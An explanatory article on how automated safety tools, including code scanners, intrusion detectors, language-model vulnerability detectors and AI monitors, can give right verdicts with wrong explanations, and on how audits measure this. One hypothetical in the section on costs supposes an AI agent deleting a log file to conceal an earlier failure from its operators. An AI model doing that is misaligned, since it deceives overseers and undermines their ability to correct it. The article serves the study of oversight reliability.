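# Wrong explanations from automated safety tools, and whether reviewers notice them

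## How a tool's verdict and its explanation can come apart

Automated safety tools inspect software or the behaviour of an AI system and report anything that looks dangerous. Programmers have run such tools on source code for decades, and AI companies now run similar ones on AI systems. Each item a tool reports, called a *finding*, identifies a place in the code or an action, gives a *verdict* (the tool's yes-or-no judgement that something is a problem) and usually adds an *explanation* (the reason for the verdict). A person then reads the finding and decides how to respond, for example by repairing the code, dismissing the warning or stopping the AI system.

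A tool's verdict can be right while its explanation is wrong, or the reverse. For example, a scanner can correctly flag a function as dangerous but name the wrong line as the cause. How often this happens, and whether reviewers notice, matters for software security and for any plan to control AI systems by having people read a monitor's reports about them.

### Where the explanation comes from

A security scanner searches source code for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Many scanners use static analysis, which means they don't run the program. These are called static application security testing (SAST) tools. CodeQL, the scanner that GitHub maintains, searches code using queries. According to GitHub's *About CodeQL queries*, the `from` part of a query declares which kinds of code element to consider, the `where` part states the conditions they must meet, and the `select` part specifies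 the offending element to display and the text that explains the alert. The person who writes a query therefore writes its explanation before anyone runs it on the code being checked.

A linter does much the same for a wider range of faults, some of them trivial. ESLint, a linter for JavaScript, sorts its rules into problems, suggestions and layout (such as spaces and semicolons). It turns a program into a tree that represents the program's structure, then runs each rule on the relevant parts of the tree. In an example from ESLint's *Custom Rules*, the rule's author writes the message "Avoid using variables named", followed by a placeholder. When the rule finds a variable called `foo`, ESLint fills the placeholder with `foo` and prints the message.

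An AI monitor is a model that reads another AI system's actions, outputs or reasoning and flags what looks harmful. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. Some monitors see only the system's actions, while others also read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors perform better when they can read the chain of thought as well as the actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, recommends monitoring the chain of thought but warns that this misses some misbehaviour.

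A monitor's explanation, also called its rationale, is easy to confuse with the chain of thought, which comes from the system being monitored. A language model writes a new explanation for each case.

### One rule, from definition to message

Semgrep, a scanner that matches patterns in many programming languages, publishes rules in full, so readers can follow an explanation from start to finish. Semgrep's *Rule structure syntax* requires every rule to carry a message that gives the reason for the match and a remedy. One Semgrep rule, *python.django.security.audit.unvalidated-password.unvalidated-password*, is for websites that run on Django, a Python framework. These sites should check that a new password is strong enough before storing it, and the rule looks for places that skip the check.

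The rule looks for the pattern `$MODEL.set_password($X)`. Words that begin with a dollar sign are metavariables, which match any code in their position, so the pattern matches a call to `set_password` on any object with any password. Semgrep reports each match as a finding unless the call is inside an `if` statement that runs Django's `validate_password` function or follows a call to `validate_password` in the same stretch of code.

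The message opens: "The password on '$MODEL' is being set without validating the password." Two more sentences give the remedy, which is to call `validate_password` first, and a link to Django's documentation. The rule's test file contains these two statements, and the rule should flag the second:

```python
password = "testpassword"
user_profile.set_password(password)
```

Here `$MODEL` matches `user_profile`, and Semgrep inserts that name into the message before printing it. Semgrep's *Rule pattern syntax* explains this step with a nearly identical example. The developer reads that the password on 'user_profile' "is being set without validating the password", along with the two fixed sentences. Of the message's 25 words, counting the link as one, only `user_profile` comes from the code under review, and the rule's author chose the other 24 without having seen that code.

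This is a templated explanation, meaning fixed text attached to a rule, with at most a few names filled in for each case. The text can go beyond what the rule tested. Semgrep looked for a validation call around the flagged line and found none. If the site validates the password elsewhere, such as in the web form that collects it, the message is false and the rule cannot detect that. The message can also be true but omit a more serious problem. The password in the test file is a literal, written into the source code where anyone with access can read it. That is fine in a test, but in a live application it would probably be a worse defect than a missing strength check, and the developer would get the same 25-word message. The finding would also have the same label, CWE-521 (weak password requirements), from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers types of software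 weakness.

Inserting a word from the code into a warning message does not always explain the warning. A sample rule in Semgrep's documentation flags buffers (reserved stretches of memory) smaller than 2,048 bytes. If the code sets a variable called `size` to 512 and then creates a buffer of that size, the message reads "Creating a buffer using size", which omits the number that triggered the rule. Semgrep has an experimental syntax that prints the number instead.

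Some rules print a fixed message with no blanks to fill in. Semgrep's *c.lang.security.insecure-use-string-copy-fn.insecure-use-string-copy-fn* flags every call to `strcpy` or `strncpy`, two C functions that copy text from one place in memory to another, and prints the same message for both. Part of the message explains what is wrong with `strcpy` and part explains what is wrong with `strncpy`, so a developer with only one call on the flagged line always sees a reason that applies to the other function.

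CodeQL's messages can include more than a name. A sample alert in GitHub's *CodeQL CLI CSV output* concerns a regular expression, a search pattern for text, that could take extremely long to run. The alert's description is general, but its message gives the character whose repetition would cause the slowdown. The longer advice in the help file is still general, because GitHub's format calls for a recommendation that covers any alert the query raises.

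A language model receives code and an instruction and writes an explanation for that code alone, rather than using a text attached to a rule. In *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), ten models each returned a yes-or-no verdict and a statement of the root cause, meaning the operation or missing check that makes the code vulnerable and that a fix must change. Such an explanation can name the actual variables and functions and trace the path an attacker would take, which no template can do. Templated explanations tend to go wrong by being too general for the case, but a generated one can be very specific and still wrong. The reviewer is also the first person to read it, whereas thousands of developers read the same Semgrep message and any of them can object to it.

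### Correct and faithful explanations

An explanation is *correct* if it is true of the code or behaviour under review, and *faithful* if it describes how the tool actually reached its verdict, whether or not the verdict is true. The Django message is close to faithful by construction because it more or less restates the rule's pattern in English, but that doesn't make it correct.

The difference is clearer in KAIROS, an intrusion detector that monitors a computer's activity log for signs of a break-in. KAIROS turns the log into a graph, in which nodes are objects such as processes and files, and each edge is an event, such as one process starting another. A neural network predicts the type of each event from what came before it, and KAIROS uses the size of the prediction error as an anomaly score, so surprising events score higher. It pools the scores over 15-minute windows, links suspicious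 windows that involve the same processes or files, and raises an alert when the total crosses a threshold. The analyst can see which events belong to the alert but not which of them raised the score. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) adds an explainer that looks for the edges that did.

Dhanuka and Rastogi checked whether PROVEX had found the edges the detector relied on by deleting edges and running the detector again. They used data from a test exercise by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which an attacker got a web server to start a command shell. When they deleted the edge between the server and the shell, the anomaly score fell by 78% and the alert vanished. When they deleted an edge that PROVEX had ranked as unimportant, a login service writing to its log, the score fell by 3% and the alert stayed. The explanation was faithful to the detector, and it was also correct, because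 the shell was part of the attack.

In a later window, after the attack, KAIROS flagged some rare but harmless events, of the sort a system maintenance process might produce. PROVEX pointed to the edges that were somewhat unusual. Dhanuka and Rastogi judge that this explanation correctly showed why KAIROS had flagged the events, and that the verdict was wrong because the detector was oversensitive. They concede that such an explanation "might justify a false positive", but they also think an analyst could use it to spot the mistake, by seeing that only an odd maintenance event had set off the alarm. They ran no formal study with analysts, so it is unknown which happens more often.

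Dhanuka and Rastogi found that standard explainers could select different edges after slight changes to their starting values, particularly where the log held redundant information, so the same alert may have more than one faithful explanation. The distinction between faithful and correct explanations is still useful in practice, because an engineer repairing the detector needs a faithful one, while a reviewer repairing the code or deciding whether an AI system did something dangerous needs a correct one.

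### Four combinations

Taking "right" for an explanation to mean correct, there are four ways for a positive verdict and its explanation to combine.

| | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right verdict** | The tool flags a vulnerable function and names the faulty line | The tool flags a vulnerable function and names a different line |
| **Wrong verdict** | The tool flags a harmless event as an attack and describes it, truly, as rare | The tool flags sound code and describes an overflow that cannot occur |

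The PROVEX false alarm is close to a wrong verdict with a right explanation, since the events were unusual but were not an attack. Lu and colleagues allow for a similar case in their scoring. If a model calls a repaired function vulnerable but its reasoning identifies the repair, they count the answer as a correct "not vulnerable".

What follows is mainly about right verdicts with wrong explanations. A benchmark that scores only verdicts counts these as successes. Lu and colleagues count them as misses, arguing that a fix built on the wrong root cause will fail, and by their measure 30.3% of the models' right verdicts rested on wrong reasoning. They treat an explanation as mismatched if it gives a different cause, points to the wrong variable, function, path or check, leaves out an essential causal link, or is so generic that nothing ties it to the code. The last condition is strict, and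 would probably catch Semgrep's text on string copying even on a line where all of it is true. A mismatched explanation is therefore one that does not describe the actual problem in the flagged item, whether or not it says anything false.

### A right verdict that blames the wrong line

Lu and colleagues open with a C function called `get_conn_text`. C marks the end of a piece of text with a zero byte instead of recording the text's length. A function that doesn't find the zero byte continues into whatever is next in memory. `sprintf` writes formatted text into a buffer without limiting its length, so it can write past the buffer's end. `strncpy` copies text only up to a limit that the programmer sets, so it looks safer.

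The defect in `get_conn_text` is in the `strncpy` call in the branch that handles Unix sockets (connections between programs on the same machine). The call causes an out-of-bounds read, meaning the program reads memory beyond the data it should be reading. `strncpy` limits how much it copies, but it still reads past the end of the source text's storage if the limit is larger than that storage and the storage contains no zero byte.

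Claude-Sonnet-4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, correctly labelled the function vulnerable. The root cause it gave was that the final `sprintf` call writes without a bounds check. It described the `strncpy` call as a partial safeguard and "good practice".

That is respectable general advice. GitHub's *Potentially overrunning write*, the help text for a CodeQL query, recommends `strncpy` over `strcpy` and `snprintf`, a version of `sprintf` with a limit, over `sprintf`. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, removed every `strncpy` call from curl's code and wrote in *no strcpy either* (2025) that "each use of it is a potential mistake". The model's explanation reads like the textbook advice applied to a case where it fails, though the output doesn't show whether the model relied on that advice. Semgrep's much cruder rule would have flagged the right line, but only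 because it flags every `strncpy` call.

Lu and colleagues' example involves no actual developer, but they predict that one who trusted the model's explanation would likely replace `sprintf` with `snprintf`. That change is harmless, may even improve the code, and looks like the right response to a report about a missing bounds check, but it leaves the out-of-bounds read in place.

### Why the action rate does not reveal the detection rate

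Reviewers' actions on findings don't show whether they notice wrong explanations, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a scanner produces 1,000 findings, all of them real defects, but the explanation is wrong for 300. Reviewers act on 270 of those 300 and on 630 of the other 700. The *action rate*, the share of findings that reviewers act on, is 90% in both groups.

The records would look the same whether reviewers noticed none of the 300 wrong explanations, and treated them just like the 700 right ones, or noticed all of them. Reviewers who noticed an error might still have acted on the finding because the code was broken. A competent reviewer who sees that the fault is in `strncpy` does not discard the finding because the message mentions `sprintf`. We therefore cannot work out the *detection rate*, the share of wrong explanations that reviewers recognise as wrong, from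 the records, which are consistent with both 0% and 100%.

The algebra is short. Let *d* be the detection rate, *a* the action rate when the reviewer has noticed the error, and *b* the action rate when the reviewer has not. The action rate on wrongly explained findings is then

*d* × *a* + (1 − *d*) × *b*

If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, the result is 0.9 for every value of *d*. Even a gap between the two groups would not be enough to determine the detection rate. For example, reviewers might act on only 240 of the 300 findings, or 80%, with *b* still at 0.9. The detection rate would then be about 11% if those who noticed the error dismissed every such finding, but 100% if they acted on 80% of them.

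Tests for overreliance, which means following a tool's advice when it is wrong, have the same problem. They typically check whether people accept false verdicts. Here the verdict is true and accepting it is the right decision, so a reviewer who fully believes the wrong explanation is still scored as correct.

Researchers need a further measurement to tell whether people believed a wrong explanation or found the real cause. They can ask reviewers what the defect is, or whether the stated reason is right, but the question itself may prompt a closer look than reviewers would usually take. The developer's patch is better evidence of what people do unprompted. A patch that changes only `sprintf` suggests that the developer believed the message, while one that corrects the `strncpy` call shows that the developer found the real cause. Some repairs, such as deleting the function, would be the same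 under either explanation, so they don't show which one the developer believed.

### What a missed error could cost

A wrong explanation does the most direct harm when it leads to a wrong fix, as with `sprintf`. A wrong fix may leave the software worse off than no fix, because someone marks the finding as resolved and people stop looking for the problem.

A developer may also learn a false lesson from the explanation. If a report reaches the right verdict but calls `strncpy` good practice, the developer has a reason to use it more, and may do so in code that the tool never checks. When a warning proves to be real, readers will also naturally assume that the tool understood the problem, and may check its next explanation less carefully, even though only the verdict was confirmed.

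Wrong explanations can also mislead later readers, who rely on the explanations in bug trackers, security advisories and incident files to learn what happened. Suppose a monitor rightly flags an AI agent for deleting a log file, but its explanation is that the agent was careless about freeing disk space, when in fact the agent was hiding an earlier failure. The operators restore the file, give the agent more storage and record the episode as an accident, so anyone who later searches the incident files for cases of concealment will not find it.

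## Audits of rule-based scanners and linters

To measure how often a scanner flags bad code for the wrong reason, researchers need code with a known defect. They usually get it from past bug fixes. A fix shows roughly where the bug was, so researchers can run the scanner on the version before the fix and compare its warnings with what the developer changed.

Deciding what counts as a hit is difficult. Under the most lenient rule, any warning on the repaired line or in the repaired function counts. A stricter rule also requires the warning to name the right type of weakness. The slowest method is to read each warning and judge whether it describes the bug, and only this method tests the explanation itself.

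### Warnings that land on a bug by accident

Early studies counted a bug as found if a tool flagged the faulty lines. In *To what extent could we detect field defects?* (2014), Thung, Lucia and colleagues took 200 defects from three open-source Java programs, identified the faulty lines by hand, and checked whether five tools had flagged them. Habib and Pradel report in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018) that a 2012 version of the study credited the tools with finding 50% to 95% of the bugs. They object that the method did not check whether a warning on a faulty line was about the bug, and that one tool flagged up to 57% of all lines.

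A tool that flags 57% of lines at random will flag a one-line bug 57% of the time. When a repair touches four lines, the chance that at least one of them has a warning is 1 − 0.43⁴, or about 97%. If a warning on any repaired line counts as a detection, the tool would score well even though its warnings are random.

Habib and Pradel ran three popular bug detectors (Error Prone, Infer and SpotBugs) on 594 real bugs from 15 Java projects and got 5,247 warnings. An automatic filter kept only the warnings that coincided with lines the developers had changed or that disappeared after the fix. Habib and Pradel then read each of the 153 remaining warnings to see whether it matched the bug fully, partly or not at all. The three tools together had found 27 of the 594 bugs, less than 5%.

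One of the rejected candidates involved a method called `multiply`, which used a fast routine for every number although the routine was only suitable for some. The developers added a check on the number's size. The tool had flagged the method, but its warning was "Missing @Override", which refers to a label that Java programmers put on methods that replace inherited ones. A developer who followed the warning would have added the label and left the arithmetic wrong. In a candidate that did match, calendar code accepted a time zone but used the default one. The tool warned that the code ignored an argument, which was the bug.

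Habib and Pradel also looked at 20 of the missed bugs. Fourteen were specific to the application, such as a special case the programmer had forgotten, and matched none of the patterns the tools look for. This helps explain the coincidences, because if a tool has no rule for a bug, any warning it prints on that line must be about something else.

### Matching the type of weakness

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) measured how much an analyser's score depends on the rule for matching its warnings to known vulnerabilities. The researchers, at the Technical University of Munich, ran six analysers on 27 programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. They first accepted any warning in an affected function, then accepted only those that also gave the right class of vulnerability.

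Tools use different names for the same flaw. Cppcheck reports the use of freed memory as `deallocuse`, while Infer reports it as `USE_AFTER_FREE`. Lipp and colleagues mapped all such names to CWE numbers and grouped the numbers into five broad classes. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) describes a similar mapping for Rust scanners.

The best analyser was a commercial product that Lipp and colleagues do not name. It missed these shares of the 192 vulnerabilities:

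| | Any warning counts | Warning must name the right class |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one affected function flagged** | 47% | 70% |
| **All affected functions flagged** | 64% | 80% |

Under the most lenient rule, which required only that the analyser flag an affected function, it found 53% of the vulnerabilities. It found only 30% when it also had to name the right class of weakness, so it did not name the right class for more than four in ten of the vulnerabilities it seemed to find.

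Even the 30% probably overstates how often the explanations were right, because the classes are so broad. One class, CWE-664, covers writing past the end of a buffer, using memory after its release, and failing to release memory. Lipp and colleagues give an example from Libxml2, a library for reading XML files, in which the function `xmlMemStrdupLoc` calculates how much memory a piece of text needs. The calculation can overflow, which means the result is too big for the computer's number format and wraps round to a small number. The program then reserves too little memory, and a later line copies the text past the end of it.

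None of the six analysers flagged the calculation. Two flagged the line that reserves the memory, because the program might never release it. Three flagged the copy, either for using a dangerous function or for not checking the size. Lipp and colleagues count all of these warnings as possible signs of the vulnerability and as giving its correct class. They argue that analysers generally mark where a flaw shows up rather than its root cause, partly to limit false alarms, since not every fault leads to a security problem.

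This seems fair for the copy, because that is where the damage happens, but it is harder to accept for the warning about unreleased memory. A developer who acted on that warning would add a call to free the memory, and the overflow would remain.

A vulnerability's root cause and its visible damage are usually close together. Lipp and colleagues had both locations for 111 of the vulnerabilities, and the two were in the same function in 92% of cases, averaged across programs. Scoring by function is therefore a reasonable test of whether a tool gets a reviewer to the right place, though it does not show whether the tool's message would lead to the right repair.

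### What warnings in vulnerable functions were about

The most detailed hand check of security warnings comes from Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review*. They asked whether scanners could help with code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the program. They collected 815 commits (recorded sets of changes) from 92 C and C++ projects that had contributed to 319 vulnerabilities, all later reported and fixed. They counted a function as vulnerable if both the original commit and the later fix had changed it.

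Charoenwet and colleagues ran five free tools (Cppcheck, CodeChecker, CodeQL, Flawfinder and Infer) on the commits. Flawfinder did best by location, with at least one warning in a vulnerable file for 89% of commits and in a vulnerable function for 52%. It is also the simplest of the five, since it mostly searches for calls to functions that have caused trouble before, much like Semgrep's rule on string copying. Together, the five tools gave warnings in a vulnerable function for 541 commits. The paper reports this as 78%, which is the share of the 697 commits in which Charoenwet and colleagues could identify a vulnerable function. The share of all 815 commits is 66%. For the other 22% of the 697, no tool gave a warning in a vulnerable function.

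The results are much weaker when a warning must also match the type of vulnerability. Charoenwet and colleagues report that only 1% to 46% of commits received a warning of the same broad type as the vulnerability. The 46% is Flawfinder's result for the largest group, which covers mishandled memory and other resources. In 2023, Li and colleagues similarly found that seven scanners for Java detected 12.7% of vulnerabilities with the correct type.

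Charoenwet and colleagues then sampled 400 of the 7,564 warnings in vulnerable functions and first used them to check the type labels, which were unreliable in both directions. The exact type agreed with the vulnerability in only 66% of the warnings whose broad type agreed, while 10% of the warnings whose broad type differed still fitted the exact type.

The paper then compares each warning with the flagged line, the public description of the vulnerability and the eventual fix. Both the line and the warning were relevant to the vulnerability in 7% of cases, neither was in 76%, and only one was in the remaining 17%. An irrelevant warning on a relevant line is a clear case of a right verdict with a wrong explanation, but the paper does not count these separately from relevant warnings on irrelevant lines, so they could make up anything up to 17% of all cases.

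These percentages are shares of warnings, so the 7% does not mean that the tools gave a correct reason in only 7% of the commits they flagged. The 541 commits had 7,564 warnings, or about 14 each. On average, a reviewer who ran all five tools would see one warning that described the vulnerability, two or three that were partly right and about 11 that were unrelated. The real distribution is surely less even, with some commits having dozens of warnings and no relevant one.

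Charoenwet and colleagues use the 76% as an estimate of the false alarm rate, but it does not show that three-quarters of the explanations were false. They compared each warning with one known vulnerability, and a function can have several flaws. A warning about an unchecked copy may be true of a copy unrelated to the known vulnerability. If one takes the tool to have flagged that line, the warning may be a correct finding about a different flaw. Its explanation is wrong only if one credits the tool with finding the known vulnerability, as happens when warnings are matched to vulnerabilities by function.

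### Sent to the right function for an unrelated reason

An irrelevant warning could still be useful if it leads a reviewer to the right function. The average commit in Charoenwet and colleagues' data changed 39 functions, and a reviewer with little time may stop before reaching the vulnerable one. Charoenwet and colleagues modelled a reviewer who reads the changed files in alphabetical order, each from top to bottom. On average, this reviewer would read 25% of the code in the changed functions before reaching a vulnerable one. They then moved the functions with warnings to the front and measured this percentage again.

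The gains were modest. Sorting functions by CodeQL's warnings per line of code worked best, reducing the share of code a reviewer would read first by 13%, from 25% to about 22%. In a commit with the median 531 lines in its changed functions, this would save about 18 lines.

Charoenwet and colleagues also considered a reviewer who stops after a quarter of the code. Relative to the unsorted order, sorting by CodeQL's warnings raised precision (the share of the functions read that were vulnerable) by up to 12%, and sorting by CodeChecker's warnings raised recall (the share of the vulnerable functions that the reviewer reached) by up to 5.6%.

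Flawfinder flagged the largest number of vulnerable functions, but sorting functions by how many Flawfinder warnings they had reduced recall by 8.6% and increased the amount of code to read before the first vulnerable function by 7.9%. Charoenwet and colleagues attribute this partly to how many warnings the tool produces. When a tool flags a large share of functions, a flag is weak evidence that any one of them is vulnerable.

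All these figures count a vulnerable function as found once the reviewer reaches it. Charoenwet and colleagues did not observe any reviewers, and they acknowledge assuming the reading order. The reviewer's response to the warning could matter more than the 18 lines. For example, a warning might point to a fixed-size array at the top of a function when the real flaw is a missing length check in a loop further down. A careful reviewer sees that the array is large enough and correctly rejects the explanation, but may then move on to the next function without reading the loop. A less careful reviewer might enlarge the array and approve the change, also missing the flaw in the loop.

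Charoenwet and colleagues suggest that a nearby warning may instead make reviewers more alert to security in general, although they caution that imprecise information can distract them. They advise examining any flagged function carefully, whatever type of problem the tool has named. This is sensible, but reviewers who follow the advice would be treating the explanation as little more than a pointer to the function.

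### Generic messages

A fixed message can also be too vague to use. In *A Large-Scale Study of Usability Criteria Addressed by Static Analysis Tools*, Nachtigall, Schlichtig and Bodden (2022) judged tools against criteria drawn from earlier research. The paper's abstract reports that more than half of the tools had poor warning messages. A later summary of the work, *Evaluation of Usability Criteria Addressed by Static Analysis Tools*, describes 36 criteria and 46 tools and gives the share as two-thirds. Both report that about three-quarters of the tools gave hardly any help with fixing the problem.

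A poor message can still be accurate, and rating a tool's messages overall cannot show how often they misdescribe a particular defect. *What the Fix?* (2024), a study of the longer documentation behind the rules, also calls the quality of warning messages "not ideal", but bases this partly on Nachtigall and colleagues' work.

Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024), in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, reviewed 89 papers and found that poor output was the most common complaint after false positives. "Poor output" refers mainly to formatting, such as files with thousands of lines of barely formatted text. Their list of problems does not include real defects flagged with wrong explanations, possibly because such cases are rare or because developers seldom notice them.

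### Audits from 2026

These studies used tool versions that are now several years old, from 2018 to 2020 for Lipp and colleagues and from around 2023 for Charoenwet and colleagues. Newer audits have more often changed the matching rules than repeated the hand check.

In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), who work for Snyk, tested the company's scanner, Snyk Code, and several AI tools on 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications. Their standard was unusually strict. A finding had to name the right class of vulnerability and, for 90 of the 108, also identify both the line where an attacker's input enters and the line where it does harm, each to within two lines. Snyk Code met this standard for 89 of the 108 vulnerabilities, and for 85 when the lines had to match exactly.

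A warning that gets the vulnerability class and both ends of the path right is unlikely to be a coincidence, so this is the best result for a rule-based tool in any of these audits. But the researchers took the vulnerabilities from demonstration applications or planted them with an AI coding assistant. Lipp and colleagues had warned that tools often detect around 80% of artificial bugs but far fewer real ones.

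Strict matching rules can also reject good findings. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's AI-based scanner Codex Security matched 88 of the 108 vulnerabilities when only the class had to be right, 80 when the file also had to be right, and 34 under the two-line rule. It often gave the first line of the right function when the dangerous call was a few lines further down, which is a much smaller error than a warning about a missing label.

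Tal and colleagues also examined 15 groups of warnings that matched no known defect, each reported by at least three of the AI set-ups, and judged 13 to be real vulnerabilities. These groups were more likely than most to be real, because several set-ups agreed on them. Of Snyk Code's own 425 findings, 336 matched no known defect. Tal and colleagues say these may be real issues, and most were of types the test did not cover.

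Lenient matching is still in use. *SAGA* (2026), which presents a new vulnerability detector, scores rival tools in two ways, and the "relaxed" way credits a detection wherever in the code it lies. This is a fair way to avoid favouring the new detector, but it also gives rivals credit for coincidental matches.

Manual review can still leave a tool's explanation unchecked. For *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent sorted warnings from BkCheck, the company's own analyser, into false alarms and real bugs. They had to write down a reason for each false alarm, but for each real bug the record kept the root cause that BkCheck had reported. If BkCheck was right about a bug but wrong about its cause, the record probably includes the wrong cause as if a developer had approved it.

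## Audits of vulnerability explanations written by language models

Auditors can test a language model's explanations more directly than a scanner's fixed messages, by establishing the real cause of a flaw and then checking whether the model gave it. Three teams audited such explanations in 2026. One found that three in ten correct verdicts came with a wrong cause, another found errors in nearly all the reasoning it checked, and the third gave a model's explanations full marks 94% of the time.

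### Wrong causes behind right verdicts

Lu and colleagues, who supplied the `sprintf` and `strncpy` example, tested ten models on 114 functions with real vulnerabilities and the repaired version of each, for a total of 228 functions. The models ranged from a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With each function, the models also received surrounding code, including type definitions, the functions it called and the functions that called it.

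Each of the ten models assessed all 228 functions with two different prompts, for a total of 4,560 answers. With the basic prompt, the model had to determine whether the code was vulnerable and explain why. With the other, it had to determine whether the code contained a weakness of the CWE type named in the prompt.

To establish the real cause of each vulnerability, Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 combine the public description with bug reports, developers' discussions, screenshots and the code change that fixed it. GPT-5 rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and two of the researchers annotated the cases rated below 4 by hand. GPT-5 also compared each model's explanation with the reference cause and marked it as a match or a mismatch.

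The verdict was right in 2,394 answers, but the judge marked the explanation as a mismatch in 725 of them (30.3%). An earlier version of the paper, titled *Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, gave the share as 36.4%.

Two of the researchers read 200 explanations that the judge had marked as mismatches, 20 from each model, and disagreed with it on six, so it seems to have rejected few good explanations. Because they read only mismatches, this check could not show how many bad explanations the judge had passed. GPT-5 had also written most of the reference causes, so if it misunderstood a vulnerability, it could reward a model for the same misunderstanding. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of how to train models to detect vulnerabilities, reports that accuracy varies across judge models with different levels of security expertise.

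### What the 30.3% measures

The models' verdicts were little better than chance (50%). They were right in 1,172 of 2,280 answers (51%) under the basic prompt and in 1,222 of 2,280 (54%) when the prompt named the weakness. Many of the right verdicts may therefore have been luck, and there is no reason to expect a model that guessed the verdict to give the right cause.

A score of about 50% on this test doesn't show that most of a model's correct answers were luck, because a model that calls every function vulnerable would get the same score. Such a model could describe every real flaw perfectly and then wrongly repeat the description for the repaired version. Lu and colleagues' results for pairs show that the models struggled to tell the two versions apart. Even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly about both versions in fewer than 30% of pairs. The models' verdicts therefore carried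 very little information, but that alone doesn't show how good their explanations were.

The denominator is a bigger problem. When a model correctly calls a repaired function "not vulnerable", there is no root cause to name, and Lu and colleagues' scoring scheme has no entry for the explanation. If the judge never scored these explanations, all 725 mismatches belong to vulnerable functions, and the rate should be calculated over only the vulnerable functions that the models flagged. There were at most 2,280 of these, so the true rate would be at least 32%. If the models' correct verdicts were split evenly between vulnerable and repaired functions, it would be 61%.

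Another total in the paper indicates that the judge read at least some "not vulnerable" answers. The judge marked 2,846 of the 4,560 answers as mismatches. Subtracting the 725 with correct verdicts leaves 2,121, nearly all of the 2,166 wrong verdicts, which almost certainly include many cases where a model called vulnerable code safe. The judge may also have read the correct "not vulnerable" answers. If so, 30.3% is a true share of all correct verdicts, but it combines failures to find a flaw's cause with failures to explain why repaired code is sound. Only the first kind reaches a developer as a finding, and the published totals don't show whether the rate for findings alone is higher or lower than 30%.

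### How the explanations went wrong

The two researchers who read the 200 mismatches also sorted the errors into 12 types. In the simplest type, the model starts from the wrong part of the code. Four types are misreadings, such as losing track of a value as it passes from one function to another, or misjudging when a branch runs. Another four are faulty inferences. A model may ignore a check that refutes its conclusion, or mistake a superficial feature of the code for the cause. The remaining three are invented details (such as a variable that doesn't exist), far-fetched attacks, and what Lu and colleagues call redundancy bias.

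Redundancy bias means repetitive, templated or common-sense text that is unrelated to the core argument, such as a general passage on the importance of checking lengths. Such a passage is the closest thing in a language model's output to a scanner's fixed message. Redundancy bias seems to be a minor part of the problem, since misreadings and faulty inferences dominated for all ten models when GPT-5 labelled the errors across the whole set. These two errors also tend to occur together, because a model that has misread a branch then lacks evidence for its next step.

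Lu and colleagues also took 100 small test programs with known flaws and rewrote them to look different while behaving the same, for example by renaming variables, splitting loops and adding code that never runs. They did not change the lines responsible for each flaw. They scored the models' answers with a reasoning F1-score, which is high only if a model flags most of the real flaws with the right cause and raises few false alarms. Under the basic prompt, the average score across the ten models fell from about 53 to 27. The paper reports this as a drop of 26.7%, but it is a drop of 26.7 percentage points, or about half the original score.

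One of these programs reserves memory for 100 numbers, releases it and then prints the first number. The rewritten version gets the 100 from a small helper function. Llama 3.1 8B still called the code vulnerable, but it attributed the flaw to a buffer overflow because the helper might return a huge or negative number. The helper returns 100 with the program's inputs. A developer who acted on this explanation would add a size check, and the program would still print from the released memory.

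Naming the weakness type in the prompt improved the explanations more than the verdicts. The share of correct verdicts with a mismatched explanation fell from 34.6% to 26.1%, while accuracy rose by two percentage points. The loss from rewriting the test programs also shrank, to 14.5 points. But the hint gives away part of the answer, and someone scanning unfamiliar code wouldn't know which type to name. They could ask about each type in turn, but that would create many more chances for a false alarm. The hint also lowered the smallest Qwen model's score on the original test programs from 20 to 5.

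### Newer models on one type of flaw

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on one weakness, the use-after-free. A program with this flaw uses a piece of memory after releasing it, when something else may be stored there. The researchers gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 the vulnerable and repaired versions of 64 functions, and two security experts read every answer.

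Accuracy was again close to chance, between 46% and 60%. The models named the right type of weakness for only 3% to 16% of all vulnerable functions, including those they missed. The other figures show how often they named the right type when they did flag a vulnerable function. GPT-5.5 flagged 49% of the repaired functions, so it was right on 51% of them. Its overall accuracy was 60%, so it must have flagged about 69% of the vulnerable ones. It named the correct type for 16% of all vulnerable functions, which is less than a quarter of the vulnerable functions it flagged. The same calculation gives about 23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 20% for Sonnet 5 and 5% for Gemma 4.

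By this measure, more than three-quarters of the correct positive verdicts were paired with the wrong type of weakness, which is far worse than Lu and colleagues' figure. Some of those answers may have described the same defect under a related label, since a use-after-free can begin as a reference-counting or timing error. Even so, a developer would be reading about a different weakness from the one on record.

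Hu and colleagues give a different number in their abstract, where they state that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. Their table does not support this. The 61% in the table is the share of Sonnet 5's appeals to outside knowledge that were wrong, for example when it claimed to recognise a published vulnerability. Sonnet 5 appealed to outside knowledge in 44% of its answers, and the other models did so in 2% or fewer. The table also shows that 34% of Sonnet 5's answers, and 19% to 28% of the other models' answers, relied on claims that the supplied code could not confirm, such as how an unseen function behaves.

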